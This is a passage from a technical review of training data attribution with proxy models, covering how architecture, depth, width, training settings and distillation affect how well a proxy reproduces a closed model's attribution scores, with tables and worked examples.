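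The results table describes its proxies as trained from scratch, but the text proxies were public pretrained models that Zhang and colleagues only fine-tuned for three epochs. DistilGPT2 is also a smaller model distilled from GPT-2 itself, so its loss of only 3 per cent shows how well a proxy derived from the target works. The owner of a closed model is unlikely to publish such a proxy. TinyStories-GPT2-3M had different pretraining, on simple stories, but it is also far smaller, so either difference could explain its larger loss.

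### Does family matter more than size?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching the target's architecture family matters more than matching its size. Results from the small image proxies support this. TinyResNet has less than a third as many weights as the plain convolutional network, but its LDS is about 1.5 times as high. It also has fewer weights than the fully connected network, but its LDS is four times as high.

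ResNet-18 does not fit the conclusion. It belongs to the same family as ResNet-9, since Zhang and colleagues count the number of layers as a detail within a family. Yet it lost more accuracy than the plain convolutional network, which is outside the family and has about a fortieth as many weights. They compare ResNet-18 with the deep version of ResNet-9, which is almost the same size and scored 0.277, and attribute the difference to closer "architectural alignment". This comparison rules out the number of weights as the cause. But they don't define architectural alignment, which is a finer kind of similarity than family, and an outsider who knows only that the target is a residual network can't judge it. ResNet-18 would be a natural guess for that outsider because it is one of the best-known residual networks.

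The experiment also tests the effect of architecture family only for images, because all the music and text proxies were transformers, like their targets. The image proxies from outside the target's family were all small, with at most 5.5 per cent of the target's weights, so the results don't show how well a large network from another family would do.

Depth is the more consistent pattern in the table. All three proxies that were deeper than their targets lost accuracy, from 14 per cent for the deep ResNet-9 to 69 per cent for ResNet-18. Making the network wider did not reduce accuracy, and halving the layers of the Music Transformer barely reduced it. Three cases are few, but they suggest that an outsider unsure of the target's depth should err towards a shallower proxy.

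### What else could explain the drops

ResNet-18 and the nine-layer Music Transformer may have scored low because attribution works less well on deeper networks in general, rather than because they differ from the target. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared influence estimates for networks of different depths on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The estimates were reasonably accurate for small convolutional networks but consistently got worse as depth increased, with lower quality for the 50-layer ResNet-50. If TRAK has the same weakness, the scores from ResNet-18 may be poor even for ResNet-18 itself. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing these scores against retrained copies of ResNet-18, which would settle the question. A low LDS on that test would mean the scores were bad to begin with, and a high one would mean the two architectures learn differently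 from the same photographs.

Training length is another possible explanation. Every image proxy was trained for 20 epochs, whatever its depth. For the music proxies, the paper's appendix gives three epochs in one place and ten in another. A nine-layer network may need more training than a six-layer one to reach the same quality, but this is conjecture, since the paper doesn't report how well each proxy performed its task.

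In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods and found that the number of training epochs was among the most influential. Five epochs worked best for a small network on handwritten digits but gave poor results for ResNet-9 on cats and dogs. Training for longer sometimes lowered the LDS, and they could not explain why. A training schedule that suits ResNet-9 may therefore put ResNet-18 at a disadvantage.

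The baselines in the table match the target in architecture, but they too differ from it in training. Deng and colleagues trained new copies of ResNet-9 for 50 epochs and new copies of the Music Transformer for 20.

*ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026), which presents a method for checking attribution in music, reports a much lower baseline for the same architecture. It used the trained Music Transformer from the same library and also computed TRAK scores from ten models. The LDS was 0.318, compared with 0.458 for the six-layer proxy of Zhang and colleagues. This difference of 0.14 between models of identical design is nearly as large as the drop of 0.17 from six layers to nine. Measured against the lower baseline, the nine-layer proxy would have lost only about 10 per cent. The six-layer proxies were trained for less time than the target, while the models in *ARIA* were trained for as long.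 This is a likely explanation for the difference and fits the finding of Wang and colleagues, though other settings may also have differed.

TRAK's settings could also favour some proxies over others. Zhang and colleagues compressed the gradients of all proxies for a given target to the same length. Wang and colleagues found that the best length depends on the regularisation constant, which many methods add to the curvature matrix before inverting it. Longer compressed gradients gave worse scores when the constant was small, but better scores when it was large enough. For one version of influence functions, raising the constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

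An outsider can't choose these settings by trying several and keeping the one with the highest LDS, because that again requires retrained targets. For regularisation, Wang and colleagues offer a rule that uses only a trained model's gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output on a test example, $F$ the average over training examples of each loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose, and $\lambda$ the constant. Then compute

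$$t_k = g^\top (F+\lambda I)^{-k} F g, \qquad \xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}.$$

$\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. The rule is to average it over a sample of test examples and choose the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5. This gave clearly better scores than no regularisation, and often nearly the best possible, on models including ResNet-9 and the Music Transformer. An outsider could apply the rule to a proxy, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on models of the same design as the target.

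Noise is less likely to explain the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues report one number per proxy, without error bars. For a single test example, a rank correlation over 50 subsets has a standard error of about 0.14. Averaging over 500 test images reduces this error, but by less than if the measurements were independent, because every image is tested on the same 50 models. To check the remaining error for ResNet-9 on cats and dogs, Deng and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five seeds and with five sets of subsets. The error bars were small except for methods that scored close to zero, so a fall from 0.324 to 0.099 is very unlikely to be chance. They did not do this check for the Music Transformer.

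Small differences are less reliable. Elsewhere in their paper, Zhang and colleagues report a second LDS for TRAK on fine-tuned GPT-2, 0.161 instead of 0.169, from what appears to be the same set-up. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, so the 3 per cent loss in the table may not be real. The same caution applies to the 2 per cent loss for the three-layer Music Transformer.

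### Earlier evidence that influence carries over

Researchers had compared influence across architectures for other reasons before anyone proposed proxies for closed models. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, (a different Zhang) wanted to know whether networks need to memorise unusual examples to classify well. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the data, and estimated the influence of a training example $i$ on a test example $j$ as

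$$\Pr[\text{correct on } j \mid i \text{ in the training set}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } j \mid i \text{ left out}].$$

This method measures influence by retraining, so it avoids the weaknesses of gradient methods on deep networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, different architectures agreed strongly on which examples they memorised and which training examples strongly influenced which test examples. The architecture still made some difference, as it does to accuracy. The result suggests that the true influences differ less between architectures than the scores of Zhang and colleagues do, in which case errors in the estimates would partly explain the poor result for ResNet-18. But the agreement was on the strongest influences, whereas the LDS adds up the scores of half the training set.

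As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained a full network once, kept its internal features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on each random sample. This failed completely to find the memorised examples and gave much worse influence estimates. A last layer on fixed features is a linear classifier, so the result is consistent with the poor performance of logistic regression as a proxy. A model that cannot change its features misses much of what a deep network learns from individual examples.

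Two years later, *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) tested a proxy shallower than its target. The researchers used ResNet-18 to estimate how much each class of images in a large pretraining set helped or harmed a network's later performance on a new task, then used those estimates to decide which classes to remove before training a ResNet-50. They found that the influences transferred "relatively well". Estimates made for one task worked less well on other tasks, though still better than chance. Whole classes are much easier to rank than single photographs, because the effect of removing hundreds of images stands out from the noise.

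Park and colleagues pointed out that attribution scores can be compared between networks with different architectures because the scores refer to training examples. The score of the hundredth photograph, for example, means the same thing for both networks. Their weights can't be compared this way, because nothing in one network corresponds to a particular weight in the other. Park and colleagues used attribution scores to find differences between networks trained with and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The values of the scores can still differ between models, and only a test against the target shows by how much.

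### When the architecture is unknown

An outsider who doesn't know the target's family has to choose a proxy from the task alone. Zhang and colleagues call attribution infeasible in this situation, but even their worst proxies scored above zero, and the plain convolutional network kept 42 per cent of the baseline. The LDS ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 among the convolutional and residual networks, which are more realistic choices than logistic regression for imitating a modern image classifier. The outsider cannot tell where in that range a given proxy falls. Querying the target doesn't solve this, because training proxies to copy its outputs hardly changed their scores.

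Later evidence is more encouraging for language models, whose family an outsider can usually guess. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) ranked training examples by influence using a one-billion-weight version of the open model OLMo 2. The researchers then rewrote the examples at either end of the ranking and trained other models on the changed data. The ranking remained useful for much larger models and for models from other families. Its effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than that of a ranking computed on the target itself, depending on the target and the stage of training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found something similar when removing examples, though scores from the target itself generally worked best. Both experiments relied on the extremes of the ranking, so there could still be large errors in the middle, where most contributors' works would probably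 fall.

Another option is to do without a proxy. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a method for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Its scores depend only on the training images and the generated picture. The method compares small patches of the two, using a formula based on the training images in place of a trained network, so there is no need to guess the architecture or train a proxy. Zhang and colleagues object to model-free methods because such methods measure the quality of data or its similarity to other data, not its effect on a particular model. If two companies trained different generators on the same photographs and both produced the same picture, the patch method would give each photograph the same score for both generators, even if removing that photograph would have changed only one of them.

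## How small a proxy model can be

A proxy has to learn from the same data as the target, and TRAK needs several trained copies of the proxy, so proxies as large as the target would take more compute to train than the target did. Outsiders therefore want the smallest proxy that still gives useful scores. Zhang and colleagues found that a ResNet-9 with a quarter of the target's weights lost 12 per cent of the LDS. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested much larger gaps in size in two experiments. In the image experiment, they computed attribution scores on narrow proxies and tested them against a wide target. In the language experiment, they compared how small and large models respond to different training sets, but did not test attribution scores.

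### Narrow image networks

All the image networks were versions of ResNet-18 with the same 18 layers. Khaddaj and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in every layer by a factor between 1/16 and 8 for CIFAR-10, and between 1/8 and 4 for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer connects every input channel to every output channel.

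They trained eight networks of each width and computed TRAK scores from their later checkpoints. They left out TRAK's matrix $Q$, because very confident networks turn many of its entries into zeros, which ruins the scores. Then they measured each proxy's LDS against the widest network.

On ImageNet, the widest network's own scores reached an LDS of 0.21, and every proxy's scores reached at least 0.19, a loss of at most 10 per cent. The paper describes the smallest of these proxies as 1,000 times smaller than the target, but the weight counts in its appendix (241,712 and 180,645,096) give a ratio of about 750. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

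These losses are small, but the baseline LDS is also low. Khaddaj and colleagues blame this on seed noise and the weakness of current attribution methods, and they warn that better methods might behave differently. Seed noise lowers every proxy's score by the same factor, so it can't explain the small losses, but a weak method could. For a photograph of a great white shark, the most helpful training examples at three widths were mostly other great white sharks, and the most harmful were mostly tiger sharks. A tiny network can learn patterns this coarse. A method that also captured finer effects might lose more when the proxy shrinks.

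The networks' scores for individual photographs agree much less than the LDS suggests. The table gives the rank correlation between each network's CIFAR-10 scores and those of the widest network, averaged over test images.

| Width factor | Weights | Times smaller than the widest | Rank correlation with the widest network's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 178,585,866 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 44,662,922 | 16 | 0.65 |
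| 1 | 11,173,962 | 64 | 0.57 |
| 1/2 | 2,797,610 | 255 | 0.46 |
| 1/4 | 701,466 | 1,018 | 0.33 |
| 1/8 | 176,402 | 4,050 | 0.22 |
| 1/16 | 44,622 | 16,010 | 0.14 |

Two sets of scores can disagree like this and still be equally accurate. Suppose each set consists of the true effects plus its own independent errors, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the true effects. Their correlation with each other is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The LDS adds up the scores of many photographs, so many of these errors cancel, but the score of a single photograph keeps its full error. If payment depended on rank, many photographers would receive very different amounts under the quarter-width proxy than under the widest network.

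The experiment also changed only the width. An outsider can be this confident in a proxy 1,000 times smaller only if it has the target's depth and layout. The deeper proxies of Zhang and colleagues show how much accuracy may be lost when the depth is wrong.

### Language models and whole training sets

For the language experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues assembled ten training distributions. Six were sources of text, such as Wikipedia, books, scientific articles and Markdown files. The other four came from algorithms that select web text, including one run in reverse to pick the most harmful examples. The researchers trained models of several sizes, from 40 million to 760 million weights, on each distribution and measured the losses on six test sets. A small model is a good guide for choosing data if the distributions that give it a low loss also give the large model a low loss.

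The paper states the size gaps in training compute, which makes them sound larger than they are. Training a transformer with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. Khaddaj and colleagues increased the number of tokens in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grew with the square of model size. A model with 57 million weights is about 13 times smaller than one with 760 million, and $13.3^2$ is about 177, close to the paper's figure of 175. The smallest model is 19 times smaller, which gives the paper's gap of about 370. (The appendix describes the small model in the 175-fold comparison differently, with 82 million weights and a gap of 85, so that figure is uncertain.)

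At the 175-fold gap, the small models' losses predicted the large models' losses well on most test sets. $R^2$ measures this as the share of the variation in the large models' losses explained by a straight-line fit to the small models' losses.

| Test set | Content | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web text | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the right ending for a passage | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a story passage | 0.97 |
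| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions | 0.97 |
| The Pile | Text from many sources | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | Questions about a given passage | 0.65 |

At the 370-fold gap, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The smallest models may lack the abilities these questions need, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. An outsider can't assume that a proxy that works for one kind of output will work for another.

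A proxy can be informative even when its accuracy is no better than chance. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, some small models scored at or below chance, yet their losses still tracked those of the large models. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which answer the model rates most likely, while loss depends on the probability it gives the right one. Suppose a model gives the right ending a probability of 10 per cent after training on one dataset and 20 per cent after training on another, while a wrong ending gets 40 per cent both times. The model answers wrongly in both cases, but its loss falls from 2.3 to 1.6.

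All these correlations concern whole training distributions, which are as different as Wikipedia and Markdown files, and each correlation has only ten data points. Khaddaj and colleagues also report results "at a per-sample level", but those samples are individual test questions, and the training data still change a whole distribution at a time. These results therefore don't show whether a small model can identify which individual Wikipedia article mattered.

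Later papers blur the distinction between the language and image experiments. Zhang and colleagues write that proxies with 175 to 370 times less compute can approximate a large model's attribution results under TRAK. Their claim combines the compute gaps from the language experiment with the attribution results from the image experiment. In their survey *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) write that influence estimates from small proxies are "highly correlated" with those from larger targets.

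For language models, the appendix to Khaddaj and colleagues' paper contradicts the survey. It compares the TRAK scores of individual training texts, computed with models of different sizes. The rank correlation between scores from the 125-million-weight and 760-million-weight models was 0.16 for LAMBADA and 0.054 for SQuAD. When the smaller model had 350 million weights, the correlations were only slightly higher, at 0.28 and 0.089. Part of the disagreement is probably noise, since the scores for each size came from only three models. Comparing two independent groups of 760-million-weight models would show how much is noise, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

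### Why width may change little

Research on very wide networks partly explains why narrow proxies work. In µP (maximal update parameterisation), the developer adjusts the initial weights and step sizes to the network's width so that each layer's features change by a similar amount during training at any width. As networks trained this way get wider, they approach a common limit, so any two that are wide enough should behave alike. Khaddaj and colleagues used µP for their image networks, which let them train every width with the same settings.

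Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks of practical size come close to this limit. They trained residual networks and transformers of different widths, mostly without repeating data. The wide networks had similar losses, similar predictions for individual test examples and similar internal features, such as which words a transformer attends to.

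If networks of two widths make the same predictions after training on any dataset, they must also respond in the same way to a change in the data. Let $f_w(S)$ be the output of a network of width $w$ trained on $S$, and $f_\infty(S)$ the output in the limit. If the two differ by at most $\delta$ both with and without an example $z$, then

$$\Big|\big[f_w(S)-f_w(S\setminus z)\big]-\big[f_\infty(S)-f_\infty(S\setminus z)\big]\Big| \le 2\delta.$$

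This bound is useful only when the effect of the change is much larger than $2\delta$. Replacing Wikipedia with Markdown files changes a model's loss a lot, so a moderate $\delta$ matters little. Removing one photograph barely changes it, so even a small $\delta$ can hide the effect. This may be why small proxies rank whole datasets much more reliably than single examples.

The theory does not explain why the narrowest proxies succeed. Vyas and colleagues found that a width of about 128 channels was enough for one pass through five million small images, but ImageNet needed about 512, and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text needed about 4,000. Khaddaj and colleagues' narrowest ImageNet proxy has at most 64 channels in any layer.

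On the harder tasks, narrow networks also behaved less like wide ones as training went on. Some of the difference came from the random initial weights, and averaging several networks removed that part. The rest was a systematic bias, and even averaged narrow networks did worse than a single wide one. Averaging TRAK scores over more copies of a narrow proxy presumably wouldn't remove this bias either.

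The agreement weakened further when Vyas and colleagues trained for many epochs. Performance on test images still converged as width grew, but performance on training images did not. Attribution depends on both training and test examples, and Khaddaj and colleagues trained their image networks for 20 or 30 epochs.

The owner of a closed model may not have used µP. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that very wide networks trained under standard settings stay stable and keep learning features in practice, although existing theory predicts that they lose one or the other. The best learning rate (step size) still falls as width grows. An outsider who copies a wide target's learning rate into a narrow proxy may therefore train the proxy badly.

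### Selecting training data with a proxy

Khaddaj and colleagues tested their language proxies by using them to choose pretraining data for a larger model. They computed TRAK scores for a pool of 80 million texts, averaged each text's scores over many questions from SQuAD or LAMBADA, and kept the texts with the best averages, about 7.5 million in all. They then trained a 760-million-weight model on these texts and measured its accuracy on held-out questions.

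The selected data beat a random selection at all three proxy sizes. The benefit did not shrink until the proxy, a model with 350 million weights, used about a quarter of the target's training compute. This threshold is rough because it rests on only three proxy sizes. The fourfold gap is also far smaller than the 175-fold gap at which small models could still rank whole distributions.

Selection can succeed even though the proxies agree poorly on individual texts. A score only slightly better than chance still raises the average quality of a selection, because the errors largely cancel over millions of texts. Improvement in a model trained on the selected texts is therefore not evidence that any particular text was scored correctly.

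Replacing the 760-million-weight model with the 125-million-weight one cuts training compute by a factor of 34, but it cuts the total compute for attribution by a factor of only about six, because the outsider still has to compute a gradient for every text in the pool. For the smallest model, this scoring takes more than 99 per cent of the compute.

Other methods use small models to choose the proportions of different kinds of text rather than individual texts. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) lists several, including DoReMi, which uses a small proxy model to choose a mixture of sources, and RegMix, which fits a regression to many small training runs. These methods only need proxies to rank mixtures correctly. *Olmix* (2026) compared how small models and models with a billion weights ranked mixtures. The rank correlation was about 0.89 for proxies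 with 15 million weights or more, but only 0.73 for proxies with one million.

Fine-tuning data give similar results. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the rankings of selected subsets correlated at 0.82 between models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), researchers used a Qwen model to choose fine-tuning data for a smaller Llama model. The selection did no better than a stratified baseline. When they kept the mixture but recalculated each example's value on Llama, the new selection clearly beat the baseline. The mixture was still useful for Llama, but the values of individual examples were specific to the model. The two models differ in family as well as size, so size may not be the cause.

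### How reliable small training runs are

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion weights, and three seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results in a small model also did so at a billion weights. With models of 150 million weights, this was true about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several small sizes did no better for the same compute.

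Reliability again depended on the test. Very small models could predict results on an easy set of science questions. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, hardly any model smaller than the target was useful. The study also supports the finding about proxies that guess at random. When the researchers used the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, small models predicted more than 80 per cent of the comparisons on HellaSwag and several other tests with 0.01 per cent of the target's compute.

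A ranking can also depend on how the experimenter trains the proxy. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on a filtered web corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied the settings of attribution methods.) The original corpus gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one.

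They explain such reversals with a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ the training loss, $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on held-out text and $H$ the Hessian of that held-out loss, one step changes the held-out loss by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^\top H\,\nabla\ell.$$

The first term is the gradient product that TracIn uses. The second term depends on the curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose dataset A has a gradient product of 1 and a curvature product $\nabla\ell^\top H\,\nabla\ell$ of 30, while dataset B has 0.8 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0085 and B by 0.0075. With a learning rate of 0.03, A lowers it by 0.0165 and B by 0.0195, so B now looks better.

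Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 datasets that differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They tuned each target model's settings to its dataset, as developers do. The rank correlation between proxies of about 100 million weights and a larger GPT-2 was below 0.75 at standard learning rates. At low learning rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxy designs.

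*DataDecide* falls short of this standard because Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset at a given model size. Its figure of 80 per cent may be partly specific to those settings. The evidence for low learning rates is also limited. The largest target models had a billion weights, and every model saw its data only once. The supporting proof covers only wide models in which only the last layer is trained, on fixed random features, and Feldman and Zhang found that training only the last layer gives poor estimates of individual influence.

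The advice may also not suit attribution. A data team wants to know how good each dataset could be after tuning, but an outsider wants to explain a target already trained with particular settings. If a high learning rate made certain examples matter more to that target, a proxy trained at a low rate could miss the effect. Wang, Wu and colleagues ranked whole datasets and did not test attribution scores, so their results do not show whether a low learning rate would raise or lower a proxy's LDS.

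## Copying the target's outputs into the proxy

The proxies described so far were trained without querying the target, so they reflect its data and general design but nothing specific to the model itself. An outsider with query access can send the target each training example, record the probabilities it returns and train the proxy to reproduce them. This is called knowledge distillation, with the target as the teacher and the proxy as the student. The aim is for the proxy to match the target's attribution scores as well as its outputs.

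### The distillation loss

Zhang and colleagues trained their distilled proxies to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tfrac{s}{T}\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tfrac{t}{T}\big)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}.$$

$s$ and $t$ are the raw outputs of the proxy and the target for one example, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum p\log(p/q)$, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ is the ordinary loss on the true labels, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of imitation relative to that loss.

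The temperature $T$ flattens the probabilities so that the less likely answers carry more weight. If the target's raw outputs for a photograph are 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 at $T=1$ but 0.88 and 0.12 at $T=2$. Flattening also shrinks the gradients of the first term by a factor of roughly $T^2$ when $T$ is large. Multiplying that term by $T^2$ offsets this.

The temperature was 2 throughout, and $\alpha$ was 0.99 for images and 0.9 for music and text. Suppose the proxy's raw outputs for the same photograph, which shows a cat, are 2 and 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, the imitation term contributes 0.327 to the loss and the label term contributes only 0.001, so the image proxies learned almost entirely from the target.

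(The formula puts the student's probabilities first. The usual form, given by Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, puts the teacher's first, which penalises the student more for missing answers the teacher considers likely.)

The loss requires a probability for every possible answer. Commercial interfaces rarely supply these, so the outsider in this experiment had better query access than most customers have.

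### What distillation did to the scores

Distillation brought the proxies' test-set outputs closer to the target's but hardly changed the LDS. It rose from 0.324 to 0.332 for the proxy with the same design as ResNet-9 and from 0.284 to 0.312 for the quarter-size one, and fell from 0.137 to 0.118 for the plain convolutional network.

| Target | Proxy | LDS with distillation | Change from no distillation |
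|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same design | 0.332 | +0.008 |
| | ResNet-9, wide | 0.334 | +0.010 |
| | ResNet-9, small | 0.312 | +0.029 |
| | ResNet-9, deep | 0.270 | −0.008 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.208 | −0.004 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.118 | −0.019 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.105 | +0.006 |
| | Three fully connected layers | 0.066 | +0.015 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.054 | 0.000 |
| Music Transformer | Same design, 6 layers | 0.456 | −0.002 |
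| | 3 layers | 0.454 | +0.006 |
| | 9 layers | 0.300 | +0.012 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 0.167 | −0.002 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.168 | +0.003 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.100 | −0.004 |

Eight proxies improved, six got worse and one stayed the same. The average change was +0.003, with a standard error of about the same size, so there is no sign of a general benefit.

Only the quarter-size proxy has a gain that might matter, since 0.029 would close nearly three quarters of the gap between it and the same-design proxy. Both versions were scored against the same 50 retrained targets, so luck in the choice of subsets largely cancels, but the gain could still come from luck in training the ten copies of each proxy. The small error bars that Deng and colleagues found for ResNet-9 don't rule this out, because they show the standard error of a mean over five seeds, and the spread of single runs is more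 than twice as wide.

As a rough measure of noise, the other changes in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.009, which would make 0.029 unusual. But it is also the largest of 15 changes, and the largest of a group tends to be partly luck. The three proxies with ResNet-9's depth and layout all improved, so distillation may help when the proxy matches the target's design or differs only in width. However, the music and text proxies that shared their target's design got slightly worse. The gain may be real, but one run isn't enough to establish it.

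Repeating the whole procedure with several groups of ten copies would settle the question. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced SOURCE, reports each LDS with a 95 per cent interval obtained by resampling the subsets. This is good practice, but such an interval would not capture the random variation from training the proxies.

The LDS may also understate the benefit of distillation, because it tests attribution scores against retrained copies of the target. If a distilled proxy learned peculiarities of the one model it imitated, they would not raise its LDS.

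### Equal outputs, different scores

Even a perfect copy of the target's outputs would not guarantee the target's scores, as two small models show:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad g(x) = 3u_1x_1 + u_2x_2.$$

With $w = (3, 1)$ and $u = (1, 1)$, both models compute $3x_1 + x_2$, so no query can distinguish them. The loss is half the squared error. The training set has the input (1, 0) with labels 2 and 4, and the input (0, 2) with labels 1 and 3. Both models minimise the loss by predicting the midpoint of each pair of labels. The test point is (1, 1) with label 3.

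Suppose the training point *d* is (1, 0) with label 2, and *e* is (0, 2) with label 1. Under both models, the error is 1 at *d*, *e* and the test point. Under $f$, each gradient equals the input, so the gradient product with the test point is 1 for *d* and 2 for *e*. Under $g$, the first entry of every gradient is three times as large. The test gradient is (3, 1) and the gradient of *d* is (3, 0), so the products are 9 for *d* and 2 for *e*, which reverses the ranking.

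For any model with a single output $f$, the gradient product splits into two parts:

$$\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z') = r(z)\,r(z')\;\big[\nabla f(z)\cdot\nabla f(z')\big],$$

where $r$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, here just the error. Distillation can match the errors, because they depend only on outputs. The bracket measures how far a change in the weights that affects one example also affects the other, and it depends on how the network is built and where its weights are.

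For logistic regression, the extreme case, the LDS was 0.0541 both with and without distillation. The gradient of the model's output is the input itself, whatever the weights, so distillation can change TRAK's scores only through the matrix $Q$ of one-minus-probabilities.

With an exact inverse Hessian, $f$ and $g$ give the same scores. The Hessians are diagonal, with entries 0.5 and 2 for $f$ and 4.5 and 2 for $g$. Dividing each entry of the gradient product by the matching entry of the Hessian gives *d* a score of 2 and *e* a score of 1 under both models. Dividing these scores by $n = 4$ would give the estimated changes in test loss. Deleting each point and refitting gives the same order, with test loss rising by 1.5 without *d* and by 0.625 without *e*.

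The cancellation is general. If $w = Du$ for an invertible matrix $D$, gradients with respect to $u$ are $D^\top$ times those with respect to $w$, and the Hessian becomes $D^\top H D$. Hence

$$(D^\top g_1)^\top (D^\top H D)^{-1} (D^\top g_2) = g_1^\top H^{-1} g_2.$$

This calculation is rarely possible for deep networks. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that these networks have singular Hessians, which have no inverse because the weights can move in some directions without changing the curvature-based estimate of the loss. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal. This amounts to penalising distance from the trained weights, and that distance depends on how the model is written. Moving $u_1$ by 1 changes the function as much as moving $w_1$ by 3, so the two models disagree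 again when $\lambda = 2$.

| Score | $f$: *d* | $f$: *e* | $g$: *d* | $g$: *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Exact inverse Hessian | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Damped, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 0.50 |

A constant of 2 is large for this Hessian, and 0.1 would keep the order correct under both models. But in a deep network, even a small constant is larger than the curvature in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

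Replacing the missing inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the flat directions, does not help either. Suppose the only training input is (1, 1), so the data determine the sum of the two slopes but neither slope alone. For the test input (1, 0), with errors of 1, the training point scores 0.5 under $f$ and 0.9 under $g$.

TRAK, the method in the experiment, usually adds no constant, according to the default settings Wang and colleagues list. But its random projection has an effect similar to adding one, because the weights with the largest gradients dominate the compressed gradients. If the projection adds the two entries, *d* and *e* become 1 and 2 under $f$ but 3 and 2 under $g$, and TRAK's ranking reverses too.

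Large networks can also be rewritten without changing their outputs. In a transformer, each attention head multiplies queries by keys to determine how much to draw on each token. Multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ leaves every output unchanged, but divides the query gradients by $c$ and multiplies the key gradients by $c$. The query weights' contribution to the gradient product between two examples is therefore multiplied by $1/c^2$, and the key weights' contribution by $c^2$.

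In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) applied such rescalings to trained transformers and ranked the heads by gradient size. The predictions did not change, but in the median of 66 tests on text classifiers, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. Kim also proved that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, provided the heads' gradients are not zero.

These tests rank parts of a network, so they don't show how much the ranking of training examples would change. Ordinary training also seems to produce much milder imbalances than the ones tested. In the eight public models that Kim examined, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired weights. This may be why a proxy with the target's design and training recipe works fairly well without distillation. A proxy with a different design differs from the target in far more than scale, and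 matching outputs doesn't correct those other differences. Matching the gradients directly would correct them, but it requires the target's weights.

### How faithfully students copy their teachers

Real students do not match their teachers as perfectly as the example assumes. Stanton and colleagues distilled a 20-layer residual network into another of the same design on CIFAR-100. The student could in principle have matched its teacher exactly, yet the two chose the same class for only about 77 per cent of test images. Agreement on the images used for distillation was 79 per cent after 300 epochs and 83 per cent after 5,000, so the main obstacle was getting the student to match the teacher even on the images it was trained on. Agreement exceeded 99 per cent only with a small network on handwritten digits.

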